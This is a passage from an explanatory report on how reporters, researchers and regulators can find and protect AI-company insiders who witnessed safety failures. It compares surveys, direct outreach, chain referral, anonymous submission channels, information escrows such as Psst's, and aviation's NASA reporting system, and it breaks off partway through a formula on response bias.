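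Open calls mainly reach people who are already worried and have decided that the matter is serious. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a reporter who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that they usually turn to the media as a last resort. Almost all of them had raised the matter informally, often more than once, and then tried an official channel without success. A newspaper's open call will therefore tend to bring in people whose companies brushed them off, fewer who got a satisfactory answer, and fewer still who never raised the matter.

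The wording of a call can make this worse. An engineer who saw a test continue after an alarm may not think of it as a "serious safety failure", and so ignore a call that asks for one. Readers can answer a call that describes events, such as an overridden alarm or a monitoring system that stopped working, without first judging how important those events were.

A call can also invite people who disagree to respond. In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign to get AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. In its post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, it wrote that every insider it had spoken to supported the idea, and invited any insider who did not to get in touch. Such an invitation takes one sentence and gives insiders who disagree a reason to answer. But it only works if they see the post, and people who think their company handles concerns well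 have little reason to read a whistleblowing group's announcements.

When an open call fails, it is hard to find out why. No replies could mean that nobody saw the call, that nobody trusted it or that nobody had anything to report. Counting visits to the page would help to distinguish these explanations, but recording who visits gives insiders a good reason to stay away. Calls can also fail by attracting too many answers from people who have strong opinions about AI companies but have never worked at one.

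### AIWI's two surveys

For its 2025 survey, AIWI tried to avoid some of these problems by combining an open call with more targeted invitations. It made a separate link for each AI company and shared the links through its network and directly with people. It then added a public call, which Koch repeated on The Cognitive Revolution while the survey was still running. AIWI collected no names or contact details, but it could use the separate links to infer which company a respondent probably worked for without asking for a work email address. However, links are easy to forward, and without names AIWI could not rule out people answering twice.

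Koch gave interim results in the interview:

- About half of the respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something they saw was a serious risk.
- None was confident that the government would understand a concern and act on it.
- More than 90 percent could not name a single organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- 55 percent worked at a company that says it has a whistleblowing policy but did not know that the policy existed, or where to find it.

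AIWI does not appear to have published the number of respondents. Koch did not mention it in the interview, and *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* (Ganz and Koch, November 2025) repeats the finding about government without giving the number. The five newest entries in AIWI's *Publications* list, which run from that article to July 2026, include no report on either survey.

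The number of respondents matters a good deal here. The percentages would fit a group of several hundred, but also one of only eleven, since six of eleven is 55 percent and ten of eleven is just over 90. Even if AIWI had drawn its respondents at random, which it did not, a unanimous answer from eleven people would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, with almost a quarter of all insiders thinking otherwise. With 200 respondents, that figure would be about 1.5 percent.

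The question about government also combined two things, asking respondents how confident they were that their concerns would be "understood and acted upon" by officials. A person who thought officials would understand but do nothing would have given the same answer as one who thought they would not understand. The published result adds together the "Not Very Confident" and "Not Confident At All" answers.

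Even so, the results suggest specific obstacles for anyone planning an approach. If insiders doubt their own judgement, a recruiter should ask what happened and leave judging it for later. If they have never heard of any support organisation, seeing one's logo at the top of a message will not reassure them. One insider told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the company's whistleblowing procedures. Someone in that position is unlikely to ask a colleague whether an outside survey is genuine.

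AIWI developed its newer survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and the questions. AIWI invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not former staff or contractors. The core part takes five minutes and an optional second part takes ten. Respondents may skip any question, including the one about where they work, and AIWI stores contact details separately from the answers. It also promises not to rank the companies, which removes one motive for making an employer look better or worse than it is.

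Anyone can claim to be one of the few thousand people an anonymous survey is meant for. AIWI describes four checks against this. It looks at how each respondent reached the survey, since it shares some links only in particular places. It watches for odd patterns in how people move through the questionnaire. It includes trivial questions about the industry that it believes only someone inside these organisations could answer. After collecting the data, it removes sets of answers that contradict each other in ways that suggest bad faith.

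These checks should catch most pranksters and automated responses, but they will work less well against people close to the industry. Someone who left one of the companies in the spring could easily answer the trivial questions, and perhaps an employee's partner could too. An honest respondent who forgets a detail, or blurs one to avoid being recognized, might look like an impostor. None of the four checks establishes that a respondent works where they say they do, and it is hard to see how any check could without identifying them.

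The survey page also contradicts itself about metadata, meaning data about a respondent's visit rather than their answers. At the top AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but further down it says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". The promise probably refers to internet addresses and cookies, which can identify a device, while the monitoring covers details such as how long a person took and in what order they opened the pages. Timings alone identify nobody, but they could help identify a respondent when combined with a link that AIWI gave to one small group, or with an employer's knowledge of when a member of staff was at the computer. AIWI could clear this up by listing exactly what it records, who can see it and when it deletes it. Until then, a cautious insider should assume that it keeps some data about the visit.

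### Direct approaches

Writing to selected people is the only method that starts from a list of those who could have seen the incident. It can reach an engineer who reads no newspapers and has no friends in AI safety. It is also the riskiest method for that engineer, because it leaves a message with their name on it.

Sending many messages does not guarantee an answer. In 2025 Samuel Shadrach, working alone, sent a guide for whistleblowers to more than 1,000 employees of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, by email and by direct message on Twitter. That is a large number compared with Koch's estimate that a few thousand people worldwide are close to the most serious problems. But Shadrach reports no replies and did not track how many people opened the messages, so nobody knows how many read the guide.

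Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, or about 14 percent. A much larger survey of AI researchers, by the research group AI Impacts, got answers from roughly a tenth of the people it approached, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Both projects asked for opinions about the future of AI, which people in the field discuss casually. A smaller share will probably agree to talk about a failure at their own company. If twelve people could have known about the broken monitoring, a cold message to each might lead to one conversation or none.

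Journalists with established contacts can do better. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, Axios based its November 2026 report on dangerous unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI on more than two dozen sources. But reporters do not normally publish how many people turned them down, so their successes don't show the usual response rate.

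The risk to the recipient depends partly on how closely the company watches its staff. AIWI lists a case from February 2026 in which OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to compare leaked news stories with internal communications and work out which employees had seen the information. A search like this could also turn up a reporter's unexpected message to a work account, even if the recipient never answered it. Wiblin cites later Wall Street Journal reporting that suggests the October dismissals at OpenAI also grew out of a leak investigation.

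Employees usually don't reply to direct approaches, but sometimes their company does. As part of its campaign on whistleblowing policies, AIWI contacted a company and asked its employees whether they supported internal channels. Koch told Transformer that one AI company then sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that usually threatens legal action. AIWI had offered the company help before and after the campaign began. Koch said AIWI had been prepared for such a reaction and remained comfortable with its legal position, but declined to name the company while AIWI was still trying to work with it.

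Neither side has published the letter, so outsiders cannot judge its legal argument. The company may have objected to the campaign's claims or to the way AIWI contacted its staff, and a letter of this kind is not a court order. The episode is still a warning, because AIWI asked only whether companies should publish a policy document, a much milder question than one about incidents. Anyone who plans to ask about incidents should have a lawyer read the messages before sending any, and should decide beforehand how to respond if the company's lawyers write back.

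### Trusted go-betweens

Many insiders who would never answer a stranger will talk to a former colleague, or to someone a former colleague vouches for. This go-between can describe the project, ask whether the insider is interested and report back without giving a name, so the reporter need never learn the identity of someone who declines. The drawback is that one more person knows about any conversation that takes place.

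Insiders sometimes use an outsider as a go-between when that outsider had not planned to be one. According to TIME, Gladstone AI, the company behind the report in TIME's headline, became a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of lab staff. People who already wanted to talk had found an outsider who asked relevant questions and understood the answers.

The weakness of this method is that a go-between can usually reach only people they already know. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, recruited through its own contacts for a series of filmed interviews on the website frominside.ai. When SMARTmania described the series in autumn 2026, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published twelve, with people who work or used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade says the group is not representative, because members of safety teams are over-represented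 and those who agreed were mostly people with something to say. Only one person in the twelve published interviews had worked at Anthropic, and that person had left.

The people in the films were frank. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. But these are opinions, which people can give without revealing anything confidential. Someone willing to say on camera that AI may kill everyone might still refuse, even in private, to describe an incident on their team. Palisade's method is therefore a good way to learn what some insiders believe but a poor way to find out about incidents.

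A go-between's failures are hard to spot from the number of sources, so the searcher should check whether the sources all know each other. If eight people from one company describe its management in the same phrases, and six of them came through the same friend, the searcher has found a circle of friends and should look for a way into another part of the company.

### Chain referral

Chain referral extends the use of go-betweens by asking every new source to suggest others. It can reach people who appear on no public list, including on-call engineers whom a search of published papers would miss. It misses people who have few contacts or whose colleagues do not trust them.

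Field and colleagues recruited 10 of their 25 interviewees through recommendations and professional contacts, more than through either of their other two routes. They asked the first participants to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject, might see it from a different angle or might disagree with them. A source who is asked only "who else should I talk to?" will tend to name friends who share their view, so asking for someone who disagrees takes the chain of referrals beyond that circle. The chain has failed if the same few names keep coming up or if it never reaches anyone outside the first team.

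Suppose a searcher has followed such chains to 40 people and wants to know what share of all insiders have heard of a certain incident. The raw share in the sample is misleading because well-connected people are more likely both to receive a referral and to hear news. *Respondent-driven sampling* is a form of chain referral designed to correct for this. Sociologists developed it to study groups that have no membership list, such as people who inject drugs. The researcher starts with a few people, lets each pass on a small, fixed number of invitations, and asks everyone how many members of the group they know.

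A person with 50 contacts has about five times as many chances of an invitation as a person with 10, so their answer should count for a fifth as much. Write d for a person's number of contacts, and let y be 1 if the person knows of the incident and 0 if not. The estimated share of the whole group that knows is then

estimate = sum(y/d) / sum(1/d)

In an invented example, 10 of the 40 people have 50 contacts each, and 8 of those 10 know of the incident. The other 30 have 10 contacts each, and 6 of them know. The raw share is 14 out of 40, or 35 percent. The weighted share counts each person as 1 divided by their number of contacts. The people who know add up to 8/50 + 6/10 = 0.76, and the whole sample adds up to 10/50 + 30/10 = 3.2, so the estimate is 0.76/3.2, or about 24 percent. It is lower because the well-connected people, most of whom know, make up a quarter of the sample but only an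 estimated 6 percent of the group.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- Contacts are mutual, so that anyone who could invite a colleague could also have received an invitation from them.
- A chain of contacts links everyone in the group, and the referrals continue long enough for the choice of starting people to stop mattering.
- People report their number of contacts accurately.
- Each person passes the invitation to a contact chosen at random.
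- The sample is small compared with the group.

Nearly all of these assumptions are hard to meet at AI companies. Need-to-know rules separate teams that might otherwise be in touch. A single project may involve only fifteen people, so a sample of ten would be most of the group. Random referral is the least plausible assumption, because an insider invited to a study of incidents will naturally pass the invitation to a colleague who knows about one. If people who knew of the incident were twice as likely to be invited as equally well-connected colleagues who did not, the right answer in the example would be about 13 percent instead of 24, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. Asking for referrals to people who disagree deliberately breaks the same assumption, so a searcher has to choose between a wide range of views and a defensible percentage. The range of views is more useful for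 finding witnesses to an incident.

The method also needs records that put sources in danger. To weight the answers and check the chains, the researcher has to store who invited whom and how many contacts each person has. A code number and a contact count don't identify anyone in a city with thousands of drug users, but at an AI company, "invited by a member of the evaluation team, knows 50 people in safety work, joined in the spring" may describe only one person. Anyone who identifies one source can use the records to trace the next. A company might also obtain the records through a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. AIWI notes that OpenAI has issued subpoenas against nonprofit critics.

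Ordinary chain referral carries some of the same risk even if nobody writes anything down, because each source knows at least one other. Asking a source to pass on an invitation to a colleague is safer than asking for names. The colleague can then decide whether to get in touch, the searcher learns nothing about those who decline, and the source doesn't have to find out what the colleague decided. A researcher who keeps records for weighting can use random codes and destroy the links between them after the calculation.

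### The first message

A fair message to someone who has not volunteered gives the sender's real name and organisation, states who pays for the work, and offers a way to check these details without using links in the message. It explains why the sender chose this person, but names a colleague who suggested them only with that colleague's permission. It describes the subject in general terms and should not harm the recipient if a manager reads it.

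A reporter looking into the monitoring failure might write:

> I report on AI safety for [outlet] and am looking into how AI companies monitor their models for misuse. I am writing because you gave a public talk on the subject last year. Please don't send me documents, code or anything confidential. If we did talk, I might ask about things your employer would rather keep private. The law may not protect you for discussing them with a journalist, so you may want to see your own lawyer first. You can check who I am through our main office number. If you are interested, please reply from a personal device and account. If not, you don't need to reply, and I won't write again.

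The sentence about what the reporter might ask later is uncomfortable to write and will lose some replies, but leaving it out would be worse. Someone who agrees to give "general background" has not agreed to discuss a confidential incident in the second conversation. Posing as a job recruiter is deception. Urging or paying someone to break a contract or hand over trade secrets can expose the reporter to a lawsuit. Offering money to data workers requires particular care, because they may find it hard to refuse a payment that an engineer would consider trivial.

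The message leaves out any question about whether the recipient knows of the incident, because even a reply of "no comment" would be a record that somebody asked and the recipient answered. It sets no deadline, since AIWI advises insiders to get legal advice before any contact with outsiders, and finding a lawyer takes time. It also leaves out any claim that colleagues have already talked, because such a claim puts pressure on the recipient and, if true, may expose the colleagues.

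If the person agrees to talk, the interviewer can reasonably follow the practice of Field and colleagues, who explained the purpose of the study and how they would protect anonymity, and asked for consent before the first question. Participants could skip any question and review their own quotations before publication. An insider describing an incident needs that review even more than a researcher giving an opinion, because the insider may be the only one who notices that their manager would recognise a harmless-looking phrase.

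## Anonymous and confidential channels

An anonymous channel protects the source best, because a recipient who never learns a name cannot reveal it by accident, under pressure or by court order. But the recipient also cannot look up whether the source works at the company, and may have no way to ask follow-up questions. A confidential channel makes checking and follow-up much easier, but the source then depends on the recipient's discretion, computer security and ability to resist a legal demand.

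It is hard to say how many insiders want anonymity. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that only 13 percent of the whistleblowers it studied had reported anonymously. But Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, and they warn that people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* reports that the vast majority of new clients want to stay anonymous at Psst, a nonprofit that offers legal help to insiders in the tech industry and government.

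### One report through five channels

In the earlier example, a company's monitoring for misuse stopped working after a release. Suppose the failure lasted three weeks, twelve people know of it, and one of them, an on-call engineer, wants to report it.

The engineer could use an encrypted submission site. Many newsrooms and nonprofits run theirs on GlobaLeaks, a free program for receiving anonymous reports. The engineer opens the site on a personal laptop through Tor, a network that passes the connection through several relays so that the site cannot see where it came from. After the engineer submits the report, the site displays a long code that opens a private mailbox. The recipient can leave a question there, such as how the engineer learned that the alerts had stopped, and the engineer can answer days later. If the engineer loses the code or decides not to return, the recipient has no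 other way to reach them. Some sites have no mailbox. When Psst opened its site in January 2025, TIME described it as a one-way system whose users had to move to an encrypted messaging app such as Signal for any further conversation.

In an anonymous phone call, the recipient can ask questions at once and notice when an answer is vague, and the caller can stop before saying too much. Withholding the number hides it from the recipient, but the phone company still has a record of the call. A colleague might also recognise the caller's voice on a recording, so the recipient should take notes instead. Before they hang up, the two need to agree on a time for another call and a code word to identify the caller, because otherwise they probably won't speak again.

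Going through a lawyer combines both kinds of channel. Conversations with a lawyer about legal advice have *legal privilege*, which generally means that a court cannot force either person to reveal them. Psst's lawyers offer a free first consultation and aim to arrange it within five days. The engineer does not have to give them a name, only a contact address that does not identify anyone, such as a new encrypted email account. The lawyer can then take the report to a regulator and relay follow-up questions and answers without the regulator learning who the source is. Beri and Baker recommend that a future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips in this way. Privilege protects what the engineer tells the lawyer, but it does not stop the company from asking the engineer about the outage directly.

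A journalist will usually want to know the engineer's name, and an editor may too, so that the journalist can confirm that the engineer has the job and could have seen the outage. The journalist promises confidentiality in return, but a court may not let them keep that promise. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows*, an account by an engineer at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, explains that journalists must learn enough about a source to believe the complaint, but a subpoena could later force them to hand over whatever they have learned. The engineer can also reach a journalist through Psst, which, with the source's approval, passes information to a reporter it trusts. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Psst looks for a reporter who specialises in the subject.

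The fifth option is a regulator. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). The engineer can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox then lets the engineer follow the case and answer questions without giving a name (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission also runs a complaints tool for the same law that requires identification and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*), so the engineer should take care to open the right form.

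Unlike a journalist, the AI Office can demand documents from the company. But it enforces only the AI Act, so the engineer's report will be most useful if it connects the outage to a duty under that law. The engineer also needs to know which legal protections apply outside the EU, where the tool's promise of confidentiality does not bind an employer.

Whichever channel the engineer chooses, the recipient's first question to the company may reveal that somebody has talked. A regulator that asks for monitoring records from only those three weeks practically tells the company what the source knew. It would be safer to ask for six months of records, or to send the same request to several developers. A journalist is less able to broaden the question this way, because fairness requires giving the company a chance to respond to the specific claim before publication.

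### Proving employment without a name

The choice between staying anonymous and being verified would be easier if sources could prove where they work without revealing who they are. Trapp's lab built several tools for this with Psst in 2025. One generates a random grocery list, which the insider emails from a work account to a personal one. Company mail servers normally attach a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages. The insider uploads the email to the tool, which checks the signature and the list and issues a credential showing that the insider controls an address at the company. The insider can then show this credential to a journalist or lawyer without revealing the address.

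Sites such as LinkedIn already verify work email addresses. A second tool creates a proof that LinkedIn has verified the user's address, without including the user's name. Former employees can use it too if they verified the address before they left.

Trapp presents these tools as prototypes, though the grocery list method has a public demonstration. They would keep a recipient from wasting weeks on a story an outsider made up. But they establish only that the source has, or once had, an account at the company, and canteen staff may have accounts too. The grocery list method also leaves a copy of the list on the employer's mail server. A company that knew about the method could search for staff who had recently emailed themselves an odd grocery list.

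### Channels inside the companies

An internal report is often the quickest way to get a fault fixed, because the people who receive it can inspect the system themselves. OpenAI has published the fullest policy for such reports among the leading AI companies, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The 13-page January 2026 version includes an anonymous channel and a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as gaps in red-teaming. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. AIWI found no appeal procedure and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It was also unclear how independent the compliance team is from the company's lawyers.

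Anthropic has published a narrower policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their reporting policies. A published policy lets outsiders judge the rules but not how well the company follows them, and none of the major developers publishes how many reports it receives or what happened to the people who made them.

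Some insiders regard these channels as a trap. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, a former insider recalls that managers automatically found out when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. A respondent to AIWI's survey expected that using an official channel would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI does not establish how common such experiences are, but hearing of even one would make a cautious colleague skip the training. An anonymous form may not help an engineer much if only twelve people knew about the outage being reported, because whoever investigates it will quickly work that out.

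### Asking a question before making a report

AIWI's 2025 survey suggested that many insiders doubt their ability to judge whether a risk is serious. They could ask an expert, but describing the problem to one may breach a confidentiality agreement.

An insider who uses AIWI's Third Opinion service submits a question through an anonymous, encrypted tool, leaving out confidential facts and anything that would identify the insider or the company. AIWI and the insider then choose independent experts together. AIWI approaches the experts, who must agree to confidentiality before they see the question, and passes their answers back through the same tool. If there is time and everyone consents, the experts can respond to one another's answers and revise their own.

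The engineer with the broken monitoring might ask, "How long can a developer responsibly keep a powerful model available when it cannot detect misuse, and what should it do in the meantime?" Experts can answer this without knowing about the outage. If they say a few weeks are harmless provided other safeguards still work, the engineer may decide to drop the matter. If they are alarmed, the engineer has a better reason to take the next step AIWI suggests, which is to consult a lawyer.

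The service has two weaknesses. An answer to a general question can be wrong for the particular case because the question may leave out details that matter. The expert in this example does not know which safeguards were still working. The question can also reveal who asked it if only one company has the problem, and an expert who works closely with the industry is the most likely to recognise it.

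Unlike a lawyer's advice, Third Opinion is not covered by legal privilege. AIWI deletes conversations 21 days after a case ends, or sooner if the insider asks, but it acknowledges that a court might force it to hand over any it has not yet deleted. This is another reason for insiders to leave secrets out of their questions.

### Waiting for a second person

Other insiders know that something is wrong but are unwilling to be the first to say so. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes that a trusted intermediary hold such people's statements and pass them on only under conditions set in advance. Its main example is sexual harassment at universities. A student deposits a complaint against a professor, and the intermediary forwards it to the authorities only if at least one other person accuses the same professor.

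Ayres and Unkovic give two reasons why people are reluctant to be the first to make an accusation. A lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish, and cannot be sure that anyone else will ever come forward. A lone accuser may also doubt whether what happened was wrong. Both problems are smaller for the second accuser, so everyone has a reason to wait. Ayres and Unkovic compare the situation to hungry penguins on the edge of an ice floe, none willing to dive in first in case a killer whale is below.

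Under an escrow, nobody has to go first in public. The engineer would deposit a statement without knowing whether a colleague had already done so, and the intermediary would release both statements together or neither. The secrecy also makes the statements better evidence. A second person who comes forward after a news story may have borrowed details from it, consciously or not, whereas two people who deposited the same details in secret could have borrowed them only by talking to each other.

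One drawback of escrow is that some statements are never matched. An engineer who would otherwise have gone to a regulator alone might deposit a statement and wait while the danger continued, so Ayres and Unkovic want depositors to keep the right to report alone at any time. They also mention a Nebraska court programme that used an escrow for settlement offers in lawsuits. The parties deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled through the programme, apparently because the other side seldom made an offer too.

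The chance of a match depends on how many people know about the incident. Write n for that number, and suppose that each of them makes a deposit with probability p, independently of the others. Someone who has made a deposit will then find at least one match with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)

If each colleague has a 5 percent chance of making a deposit, the engineer who shares the secret with eleven colleagues has a 43 percent chance of a match. If only four people know, as with a decision made in a small meeting, the chance drops to 14 percent. The real figures could be higher or lower because colleagues influence one another. Two friends may agree to make deposits together, or one dismissal may frighten all twelve. Still, an escrow generally works better when more people know about the problem.

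### How Psst matches statements

Psst's online "safe" applies this idea to tech and government insiders. Psst describes the matching as follows:

1. The insider enters a statement, the name of the company and the area of work. The browser encrypts the statement before sending it, but the company and the area of work stay readable to Psst's lawyers.
2. The lawyers look for deposits that have the same company and area of work.
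3. If they find some, they decrypt the statements of those depositors who asked for advice in the event of a match.
4. They contact each depositor separately and confidentially. Neither learns who the other is, unless both later decide to act as a group.

An insider can skip the wait and ask for a lawyer immediately. Psst's matching differs from the university example because a professor's name is a precise label, while an AI incident has no name that every witness would use. The engineer might choose "security" as the area of work while a colleague who reviews flagged conversations chooses "content moderation", and Psst would miss that both had described the same outage. Two people who both chose "AI safety" might have quite different complaints, which the lawyers would discover only after decrypting both. Ayres and Unkovic warn of another bad match, in which one person alleges something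 serious and the other something trivial. Releasing the two together would leave the first person as exposed as if they had reported alone.

In Psst's current system, which it calls Version 1.0, people compare the labels and the lawyers hold the key that decrypts the deposits. Nothing technical prevents the lawyers from reading an unmatched statement, so depositors have to trust their promise not to. Trapp's lab has built a prototype that would remove the need for that trust. It splits each encrypted statement into fragments and stores them on servers run by different organisations, which would release their fragments only after enough matching statements had arrived.

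The safe was little used in its first year. Co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN that Psst had received roughly 100 requests for support, including deposits by 55 employees, and had found at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, so Psst has mostly been a way to find legal help. Gibson said Psst needed to make the matching feature better known. One of its first cases, which TIME described, does suggest that disclosing information as a group protects people. A group of former Microsoft employees revealed that the company was marketing its AI to oil companies, and Gibson said Microsoft could not immediately tell which of them had provided the information.

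### How a source gets found out

A channel can work as designed and still fail to protect the source, because the information itself can identify them. Suppose a news story about the monitoring outage mentions that the source attended a meeting about it and has since changed teams. Of the twelve people who knew about the outage, five may have attended the meeting, and only one of those five may have changed teams. Each detail looks harmless by itself, which is another reason to let the source review the text before publication.

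OpenAI has reportedly automated part of this search with the special version of ChatGPT described earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the tool finds files and chat channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The account comes from one person who spoke to the news site The Information, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

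The search starts from the published text, so Tor and encryption do not protect against it. It can also cast suspicion on an innocent colleague who opened the same file. A recipient can make the search less useful by leaving out exact figures and phrases that appear in only one document, and by preferring facts that many people have seen. Waiting a few weeks may also help, since more people will have heard about the matter by then.

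Writing style can also help identify a source. People have habits of punctuation, spelling and word choice that they seldom notice, and software can compare these habits across texts. The comparison is easier when there are few suspects and many samples of each one's writing, as when an employer has years of messages from twelve engineers. A journalist should therefore paraphrase an anonymous message instead of printing it. An insider who asks a chatbot to rewrite the report to disguise their style creates another copy, and may be giving that copy to their employer if the employer runs the chatbot.

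Using a work device can expose an insider even if the channel is well designed. Psst's login page warns visitors that their employer may already have logged the visit if they are using a work computer or network. Deleting the browser's history will not remove that log. A personal phone is not necessarily safe either, because a workplace app on it may let the employer monitor the owner's activity. An insider who has already opened the site at work should at least tell the lawyer, so they can plan for the possibility that the company knows.

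Some channels are less anonymous than they sound. Insiders can use *AI Tracker Tips*, a Google form created inside the AI company Conjecture, to submit "anonymous tips" about risky developments for publication in a newsletter, but the form requires an email address. Perhaps the organisers mean only that they will publish tips without names, which would make the channel confidential rather than anonymous. A source who understood this could decide whether to trust the people behind it. Someone who took "anonymous" literally might enter their usual address and find out too late that the recipients, and possibly Google, knew who they were. The organisers could solve this by making the address optional and explaining who can see the answers.

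### Why insiders should trust a recipient

Almost every channel requires insiders to place some trust in the people who run it, and most of those people can offer little evidence that they deserve that trust. Psst says it will not willingly hand over deposits and will fight any attempt to force it to, but an insider cannot test this promise in advance. TIME pointed out that an opponent could sue Psst for the decryption key, and that legal privilege protects people only against opponents who respect the law.

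An insider can check, for example, who pays for the channel, which country's courts have power over it and how soon it deletes messages. Outside experts can examine the software, as they regularly do with GlobaLeaks. It is harder to judge how the staff would behave under pressure. A recipient that has protected its sources for years can point to that record, but most organisations that serve AI insiders are only a few years old. Sources who have stayed anonymous also cannot vouch for the recipient in public without identifying themselves.

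A well-designed reporting channel can still go unused if the reports go to the wrong recipient. In October 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight learned after landing that they had flown dangerously close to the ground on a night approach. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. In December a TWA aircraft crashed, and the following spring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme for such close calls. According to General Aviation News (2012), it did not receive a single report. The programme asked pilots to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences.

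### Aviation's confidential reporting system

In April 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports, with money from the FAA. NASA has no power over pilots' licences. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than two million reports by the end of 2023, from air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew as well as pilots.

A pilot who taxis onto the wrong runway and stops before anything happens can report it to NASA on a form with a strip at the top for name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the pilot to clear up anything missing or confusing. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot as proof of the report, deletes its own copy of the identifying details, and destroys the original report. If the runway markings were confusing, NASA can alert the airport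 without revealing who reported them. After one such alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that marked a closed area.

ASRS therefore starts as a confidential channel and later becomes an anonymous one. NASA keeps the pilot's name while it may need to ask questions, then removes it. Some channels for AI insiders could do the same, but a journalist who may have to defend a story in court, or a regulator preparing a prosecution, may need to find the source again years later.

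The pilot also gets something in return. If the mistake broke a rule, the FAA can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the mistake was inadvertent, and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report to NASA within ten days of the mistake, or of becoming aware of it.

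The FAA may not use the reports themselves to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports of that kind to the responsible agencies with the names still attached. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA also bars ASRS analysts and managers from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

AI has no equivalent of this arrangement, and one would be hard to build. The FAA can promise not to take away the licences that pilots fear losing, but AI insiders mostly fear their employers, and no regulator can promise that a company will not dismiss someone. A law can at most make dismissal illegal and provide compensation afterwards.

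Removing names would also conceal less in AI than it does in aviation. ASRS reports describe familiar mistakes that any of thousands of crews might have made, and NASA can delete the airline's name without making a lesson about a runway less useful. A report about the Hugging Face break-in would identify OpenAI even with every name removed, because only a handful of developers run that kind of cybersecurity test. An AI version of ASRS would probably work best for smaller, more common faults that staff at several companies might recognise, such as alerts that nobody reads.

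Some of the other conditions are easier to meet. A government could have the reports sent to an agency that does not regulate AI developers, and forbid the regulator to use them against the people who send them. The agency would need analysts who understand AI systems but have no current ties to the developers, and it would compete for them with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

### What the number of tips means

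NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Over that time, more people learned about the system, more aircraft flew, and NASA made it easier to report online, so the increase does not mean that flying became 22 times more dangerous. The yearly total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. NASA warns users that the number of reports about a problem does not show how often the problem occurs. NASA also does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The FAA says that fewer than 20 percent of them enter the public database.

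Tip totals can be badly misleading, as figures from the SEC, the US financial regulator, show. The SEC received about 24,980 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2024, up from 18,354 the year before. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) reported this as a record with "an important asterisk", because two people had sent more than 14,000 of the tips and everyone else had sent fewer than 11,000. In fiscal 2025 the total rose to about 27,000, of which the same two people sent about 12,000, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Tips from everyone else therefore rose by about 4,000, roughly twice the increase in the total.

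The SEC also paid more than $255 million in rewards to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). That is about one reward for every 530 tips, but this is not a success rate. A reward requires a case that leads to more than $1 million in penalties, and such cases take years, so most of the 47 had probably sent their tips long before 2024. A tip can also be true and useful without leading to a penalty of that size.

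The SEC knew that two people sent more than half of its tips in fiscal 2024. The operator of a fully anonymous channel might never notice a similar pattern, since the same person can return under a new code each time. The operator also could not ban that person, and its staff would have to read every message in case one was important. At the scale of Psst's first year, one persistent correspondent could double the number of requests. An organisation that publishes how many messages it receives should also say how many different people it believes sent them, and how many of those people it was able to question.

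## Who answers and who stays silent

An organisation can know how many people wrote to it without knowing what share of all insiders has seen a safety failure. Insiders who know of one usually answer at a different rate from those who do not, and this difference matters more than the number of answers.

### How unequal answer rates distort a result

Suppose a share p of all insiders knows of a certain unreported failure. They answer a survey at rate a, and all other insiders answer at rate b. Among the replies, the share from people who know is then

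share among replies = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

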